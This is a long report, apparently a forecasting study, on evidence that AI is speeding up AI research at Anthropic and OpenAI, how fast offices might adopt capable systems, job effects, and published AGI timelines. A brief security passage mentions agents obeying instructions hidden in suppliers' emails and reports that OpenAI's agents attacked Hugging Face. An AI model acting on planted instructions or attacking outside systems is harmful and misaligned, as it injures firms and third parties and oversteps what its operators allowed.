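| 10 times as productive | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 2.0 | 10 |

With partial replacement, research has no fixed ceiling, but each further doubling takes eight times as much labour. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which possibility is right by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but the results were inconclusive. Whitfill and Anson Ho then argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that the debate needs experiments. The cleanest experiment would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing, but it would be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

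Better algorithms may also help little without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the software level or the compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising the software level from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more chips. If the real relationship is anything like this, even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would soon need more computing power to make further progress.

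Acceleration may also come in spurts, because AI is much better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, the total would only halve. Some processes also have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that a computer can check easily, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

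Bottlenecks are hard to see in advance. If a tenth of research can't be sped up and research as a whole now runs 1.6 times as fast as before, that tenth takes up only 16% of the time. At five times the original speed, it would take up half. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects this pattern, with hard-to-automate tasks filling more of its researchers' time and computing mattering more as other constraints ease.

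### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic publishes several measures of how far AI has taken over its research, but most of them track activity rather than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original paper on time horizons, argues that this implies coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because an agent may write fifty lines where a careful programmer would write ten. Some of his colleagues disagree.

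Another measure is the share of AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put this at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates this trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the share doesn't directly measure speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

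Anthropic has also tested judgement, which automating the remaining work would require, by comparing Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is one of the more important results because sceptics often say judgement is the part of research that AI can't do. But choosing between options on a given question is easier than deciding which question to ask.

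The largest estimates come from staff surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model in October thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if research as a whole sped up by the same factor, a doubling would reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold only if the two models were less than 4.5 index points apart. The surveys were informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

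METR has good reasons for its scepticism. In early 2025, its own trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. When METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, their median answer was that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who finishes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has saved time, but might never have made the chart without AI. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

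Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition of productivity gains from AI. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical employees who all worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point, and a gain of that size would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner.

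Anthropic's official estimates have been lower than its employees'. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5.

### METR's investigation

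On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an outside investigation that had far more access than any before it. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and software efficiency, spending on agents, and attempts to credit progress to particular staff. They also held about 15 interviews. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

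METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR's overall estimate, the rough doubling mentioned in earlier sections, applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

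METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, Infobae reports, but calls that figure very uncertain. If the estimate is right, other causes alone would have raised the growth rate to about 1.18 times the old one, and AI's speed-up of research would be about 1.6 times. Staff told METR that AI helps mostly as an assistant, with people still in charge, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

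The acceleration is surprisingly large given how much past progress came from compute. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a year's growth in software adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's index and a 4.5-fold increase in training compute adds about 10. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and total progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, software must contribute about three times as many points as before, which would mean a thirtyfold gain in efficiency each year instead of a threefold one. The conversion is rough because Anthropic's index is not quite the same as Epoch AI's, but either Anthropic's software has improved extraordinarily fast or Anthropic's index overstates the change.

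METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so bias towards this result is less likely. Some of its members still disagree about how to interpret the data.

The estimate also varies with the models included. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest internal models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make this reading hard to maintain. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, so the case for a lasting change in pace depends heavily on a few recent results that outsiders can't check.

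The size of the acceleration depends just as much on the earlier rate. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from comparing a year of reasoning models with a period that partly predates them. METR says causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

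uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, gives its reasons for thinking the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has at times understated improvements in real work.

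METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed at the present speed of progress, as the arithmetic above shows.

The greatest weakness is that outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit the evidence together. But METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and say how far they depended on hidden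 material, so Anthropic could not reverse the result by editing the report.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He writes that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

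### A more modest picture from OpenAI

OpenAI uses agents as heavily as Anthropic, but its results look much more ordinary. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to iXBT. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024.

The average is consistent with a recent acceleration, but only a short one. If OpenAI's pace had doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the faster pace could have lasted only about ten weeks, given the average of 16.4 over 14 months. Anthropic may have moved ahead in automating research. METR's figure may also be partly due to a slow starting period, since it is measured against Anthropic's past progress.

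Activity at OpenAI has grown far faster than its index. The median researcher there used agents worth about $2,400 a day at public prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. The October figure is twice the cost of a professional working eight hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR used in its contest. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. TechRadar points out that such figures do not show that science is progressing faster. Much of the extra work may go into experiments that nobody previously thought worth running.

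OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. This is close to the survey that Cunningham and colleagues want, and it allows a rough estimate of the agents' value. If labour counts for a third of research and computing for the rest, a team that lost 40% of its staff would do 84% as much research, and one that lost 30% of its computing would do 79%. Agents that make up for such losses would therefore raise research output by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, far less than a twelvefold gain. People may be poor judges of trades they never have to make, but the staff at least had to compare AI with something they would miss.

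People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's specialists in later-stage training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Researchers who work on the first stage of training said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Researchers also think they are better than AI at choosing what to investigate, but one was not at all sure this would last.

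OpenAI has released another data series that does show a sharp acceleration. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the average error the company's models make when predicting text they have not seen before, which is the skill they learn in the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the error barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the error explains part of the curve's shape.

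The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to years of research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. A company can therefore speed up sharply without a strong feedback loop, which is a reason for caution about METR's 80%. Pachocki nevertheless expects that AI could produce many basic advances in quick succession in this stage of training as soon as 2027. He points out that a modest improvement in prediction enabled a model to start answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another, and he thinks simple ideas in machine learning may have gone unnoticed in the same way.

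The combined evidence suggests that by late 2026 AI was speeding up research at the leading companies by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, and that the effect was growing. It does not establish that the loop had become self-sustaining.

### What faster research would mean for office work

AI could become capable of most office work by 2036 without such a loop, since the trends in earlier sections already reflect the pace of human research. The loop matters partly because it could make up for slower growth in computing. In the slowdown described in the previous section, annual growth in training compute falls from 4.5-fold to 1.7-fold. To compensate, software would have to improve about eightfold a year instead of threefold, which is 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR's result seems to imply a larger speedup than this for Anthropic's software. If research can continue at that speed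 with fewer new chips for experiments, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year need not fall after 2030.

But the acceleration may cover only some of the capabilities that office work needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development, so software could get better at writing software, with each round of improvement faster than the last, while its ability to deal with an angry supplier improved no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, and they expect it to be strongest in programming, games and mathematics. METR's estimate likewise concerns well-specified tasks, and its researchers are even less certain about the effect on broader, less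 clearly defined work.

How much difference this makes depends on how much of the speed-up on checkable work carries over to work that depends on judgement. Suppose that, at the old rate of progress, AI would need four years to master the checkable part of an accounts job and twelve years to master the part that depends on judgement. If progress doubles on checkable work alone, the first part takes two years but the second still takes twelve, so AGI still arrives after the end of 2036. If half of the speed-up carries over, judgement improves 1.5 times as fast and takes eight years, which brings AGI forward to the end of 2034. Nobody has measured how much carries over in practice. OpenAI's agents do well at some communication tasks, as the section on task lengths described, but their success is little evidence of whether better AI research has sped up progress on those tasks.

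Beren Millidge argues that most progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. If he is right, faster research will help programming more than accounts work, which needs the records of decisions and their results described in the previous section. Firms would have to collect those records or let agents learn on the job.

A new training method could get round much of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates itself while in use. This ability seemed the most likely to need a new idea, and finding it would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But METR has concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and a way to learn a job from a handful of awkward conversations would be such a contribution.

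## How fast offices would adopt a capable system

Even if AI research moves quickly, most offices could take years to adopt a system that can do most office work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-developed case for expecting this delay. They call their view "AI as normal technology", where "normal" means comparable to electricity. They expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but gradually.

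### Four stages, each with its own speed

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new abilities, such as those of language models. In the second stage, developers turn these abilities into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In early adoption, individuals learn what the products are good for. In the final stage, adaptation, organisations change their structure, contracts and rules.

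Better models mainly speed up the first two stages. Adaptation often requires many people to agree, and a clever system can't do that for them. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they therefore expect large effects on the economy to take decades, even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Slow adoption need not delay the first capable system, as the opening section noted.

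Their position on recursive self-improvement has shifted. In the guide, published in September 2025, they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) made the exception part of the thesis, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he still thinks no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

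Research at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, but people still direct most of it, so it is not clearly such a discontinuity. Even a self-sustaining research loop would affect offices only through the systems it produced, and employers would still have to decide what those systems may do.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like past technologies. This is correct, because almost any invention has small effects in its first few years. The case for a long delay has to rest on the reasons earlier technologies spread slowly, which economic historians have studied most closely for electricity.

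### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the slow adoption that followed to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts their share at 78% in 1929, 45 years after the first factory used one.

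A steam-powered factory had a single large engine that turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Some machines had to stand close to the engine, even if that meant moving the product back and forth across the building. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept everything else, and productivity barely improved, as the History News Network recounts.

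The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order the work was done. One department could shut down for alterations while the others kept running. Workers who controlled their own machines also needed more training and different contracts.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute much of the delay to cost. Replacing a steam factory that still worked was unprofitable, and electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen sharply, and employers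 had begun to choose and keep their workers more carefully.

Some of these reasons apply less to offices. A firm can rent AI over the internet without demolishing a building. It can also save more from a simple substitution. A factory owner who only replaced the engine saved some fuel, but an employer who replaces a clerk with an equally good system saves a salary, and salaries are a large part of an accounts department's costs. Offices could therefore gain a lot before redesigning their work, provided the system can do the clerk's whole job. If it can do only parts of the job, they would have to redesign their work to gain much, as the factories did.

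### Why productivity may fall before it rises

Redesigning work takes time, and productivity statistics mostly leave out what that time produces. Suppose ten employees each process 10,000 orders a year. Two spend the first year tidying the records and rewriting procedures for AI instead. The department processes 80,000 orders rather than 100,000, so measured output per employee falls by 20%. The next year, all ten go back to processing orders and handle 13,000 each.

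Output per employee dips and then rises above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve because its graph is shaped roughly like a J. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that an important invention can seem to harm productivity at first because the investment and learning it requires don't yet add to output. The two employees in the example spent the year creating something valuable, but the statistics record only the missing orders.

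The J-curve makes it hard to draw conclusions from weak productivity figures. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, the absence of a visible effect on the whole economy could mean that firms are integrating AI slowly or are at the bottom of the curve. Comparing firms that reorganised early with similar firms that only bought subscriptions would be more informative. If the early group didn't pull ahead after a few years, the J-curve would start to seem a less plausible explanation for the weak figures.

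### What the remaining fifth of a job does

Bottleneck tasks limit the gain from automating an office job just as they do in AI research. If AI does 80% of a job instantly and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, output per worker rises at most fivefold. If someone also has to spend a tenth of the job's original time checking the AI's work, the limit falls to 1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3 times.

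Programming already shows a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite research on 100,000 developers that found AI agents had increased the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. If writing code became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% gain would mean that coding had been about 26% of the work. That is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. (The calculation is only rough, because agents may write longer code and releases differ in size.)

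Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They think AI has already compressed the middle layer, and that better models alone won't remove the other two. Their argument is less convincing for a system that meets the definition of AGI used here. Deciding what to build requires knowledge of users and the organisation, which a system able to learn a job could acquire. Accountability may still require a person, but one manager already answers for the work of several clerks.

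Whether jobs disappear depends on how much more work customers want when it becomes cheaper, which economists measure by the price elasticity of demand. Suppose labour is the only cost, so a fivefold gain in productivity cuts the price by 80%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, demand is multiplied by 5ᵉ and the number of jobs by 5ᵉ/5.

| Elasticity | Work demanded | Jobs compared with before |
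|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11 times as much | 224% |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to be highly elastic, because people keep finding uses for more of it. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. Accounts work is probably closer to farming. A wholesaler has roughly as many invoices as orders, and cheaper bookkeeping doesn't create many more.

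Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes research by the economist David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT on the past 40 years of automation. Computers took over accounting clerks' routine tasks and left those that needed more expertise, such as solving problems. The clerks' wages rose and the number of jobs fell. Automation left inventory clerks with simpler tasks, such as counting stock, so their wages fell and their numbers rose.

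### How much firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best data on adoption. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. For several years it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A firm that uses AI only for customer service now counts, so the old and new figures aren't comparable.

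On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied. This is slightly more than firms had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% of firms said they would be using AI within six months.

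Large firms are well ahead of small ones in adopting AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the latest surveys, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

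Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they ask different people. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who choose to take a business course are unlikely to be typical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) gives 66% for small firms. Employees may also use AI when their employer doesn't report it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025.

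None of these figures shows how much work AI does. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of hours is more comparable to the share of factory power that came from electric motors, and it would put AI about where motors were in 1899. But the estimate predates the agents of 2026, so the current share is probably higher.

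In a study published in March 2026, Anthropic compared what AI could do with what people used it for. According to Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда*, a Latvian news report in Russian, AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but the study recorded use for only 33%. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work was 90%. The gap between 94% and 33% is a poor measure of slow adoption because AI can help with a task without being able to do it alone, and using it for some tasks may not be worth the trouble. Anthropic also has far better data on its own customers' use than on that of its competitors' customers.

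### The dispute over young workers

One of the clearest signs that AI is affecting jobs is a fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 16%. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford estimated that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Anthropic's study found that young people's chance of getting a job in the most exposed occupations may have fallen by about 14% since 2022, but that unemployment in those occupations had not risen substantially.

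Other research finds no effect, including a Danish study that Esposito and Zhang cite. They also compared American industries and found no relationship between exposure to language models and the jobs that firms created or cut up to early 2026. They work with the AI company micro1, but they don't overstate this result. They acknowledge that their model predicts this pattern when AI spreads slowly, and that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

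These results can be consistent. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 16% fall in their employment would remove only 1.3% of its jobs, which an analysis of whole industries could easily miss. It is harder to tell what caused the fall. Some technology firms hired far too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, which would hurt young applicants even without AI. The payments company Block, for example, more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic, then blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Still, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, Federal Reserve economists estimate that software employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. AI has probably reduced junior hiring somewhat, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of other causes.

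Layoffs are a poor guide to the pace of adoption, because firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it will be 41% smaller after five years. However, Krass cites a survey in which eight in ten executives said AI had so far affected neither employment nor productivity at their organisations.

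The speed of adoption affects workers as well as forecasts. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a large gain in AI efficiency that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent, because firms have time to expand and start new products.

### A system that can fill a post

Most of this evidence comes from tools that help with parts of a job. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker might spread faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the argument that such a system could adapt to the organisation and solve many of its own deployment problems. Firms already know how to take on a new employee, which is much easier than dividing work between eight people and a tool that does parts of each person's job.

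New firms would have even less to reorganise. They were an important route to change in the computing era, since Esposito and Zhang find that American firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers by 1998. But reaching that share took twenty years, and most workers were still at older firms.

Early adoption has also been unusually fast. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the share of American employees who use AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years, while the internet took about five years to become as widespread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Revenue has risen just as quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $135 billion a year, according to the press estimates given earlier. That is very high for such new products, but it would pay only about 1.7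 million full-time office employees at $40 an hour.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that releasing a product does not by itself change how people work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but took about another year to reach 200 million. Their point is fair, although spending on this scale is harder to attribute to curiosity. The case for rapid adoption then depends on whether a capable system could overcome the obstacles of liability, security, trust and cost.

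If an AI system pays $50,000 to a fraudster, the firm can't discipline the system, and it bears the loss unless its contract with the developer says otherwise. A cautious firm would therefore let AI approve small payments and have a person approve large ones. This would limit losses but preserve few jobs. Liability will matter more in medicine and law, where professional rules may require a qualified person to make decisions.

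Security could cause longer delays. An agent that reads suppliers' emails may follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in one of them. People also fall for fraudulent emails, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI system may work on every copy until the developer fixes it. Employers also have reason to worry about what an agent might do on its own, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Restricting an agent's access makes it safer but leaves more of the job to people.

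Trust depends largely on a record of reliable work. Suppose a firm runs an AI system alongside its accounts employee, who handles 300 invoices a week, and finds no serious error in three months. From those 3,900 invoices, the firm can be 95% confident that the system's true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,300. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 invoices without a serious error, which would take almost two years. A developer with a thousand such customers could collect results from that many invoices in less than a day. Trust could therefore build quickly after the first firms adopt the system, as long as the system makes similar mistakes everywhere and firms share their results.

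Cost will delay adoption if the first capable systems need a lot of computing or checking. Esposito and Zhang's model, like the cost test in the opening section, counts retries, review and correction as well as computing, so cheaper chips may help less than greater reliability. Krass describes an MIT estimate that automation with computer vision would be worthwhile for tasks that account for less than 4% of American pay. The estimate is a reason for caution, but it probably understates the potential of AGI, because a general system can spread its development cost over many more tasks.

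### From the first buyers to half of office work

Past adoption rates give a rough idea of how long this might take. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of adoption (the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't) grow at a steady rate. The odds grew by about 16% a year for electric motors from 1899 to 1919, and by about 65% a year for AI use among American firms between November 2025 and October 2026.

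| Rate of adoption | From 5% to 50% | From 5% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | 20 years | 30 years |
| Current AI use among American firms | 6 years | 9 years |

The faster rate is probably too optimistic for a change in who does most office work, because the Census data count a firm as a user even if it uses AI for very little. The slower rate is probably too pessimistic, because offices don't have to replace their buildings. If a capable system were doing 5% of office work by the end of 2030, it would be doing half by late 2036 at the faster rate and by 2050 at the slower one. For the change to happen across the economy by the deadline, a capable system would therefore have to arrive early and spread about as fast as much lighter use of AI is spreading now. Such a system could become affordable to deploy much sooner, because that doesn't depend on how many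 firms have already bought it.

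## What AI companies and forecasters predict

Company executives and professional forecasters have used much of this evidence to predict dates for advanced AI. Most of those dates fall before the end of 2036, but few are for AGI as defined here. Some are for an AI that can run a research laboratory, and others are for machines that can do every job in the economy.

### Dates from inside the companies

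By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, 2025). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since lengthened his forecast and then shortened it. According to Tom's Guide, he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or a little sooner in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 by October. The late end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

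Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the prediction closest to this report's question. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months, naming accountants among those affected. The 18 months end in August 2027, so the forecast can soon be checked.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei put the chance of what he calls powerful AI within ten years at about 90%. He also had a hunch, with roughly even odds, that it would arrive in one to three years. Powerful AI is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, so he should think AGI by 2036 is even more likely.

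| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI | 5 to 10 years | Executive's estimate |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Executive's estimate |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Most professional tasks | 12 to 18 months | Executive's estimate |
| Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | Powerful AI | About 90% within 10 years | Executive's estimate |
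| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Tao Lin, Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Broadly superhuman AI | End of 2027 | Employee's personal view |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company can set a goal it has only a modest chance of meeting. Lin, who works on safeguards for Claude, stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, according to People Matters. He expects AI to match or beat the best experts in almost every profession, but thinks a shortage of robots would delay the loss of physical jobs.

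### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

Forecasters outside the AI companies give dates up to ninety years apart. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, which published a revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. The latest come from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) and on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, fall in between.

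| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | If it arrives before 2100 |
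| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | If it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Their milestone is also very demanding, because AI would miss it if it remained worse than a good professional in even one occupation. The harder milestone on Metaculus includes assembling a complicated model car with robot hands, which office work doesn't require.

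Wording has its largest effect in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. The second group's date was 69 years later. The two questions were nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) nevertheless concludes from this kind of gap that most disputes about AGI dates are really about definitions.

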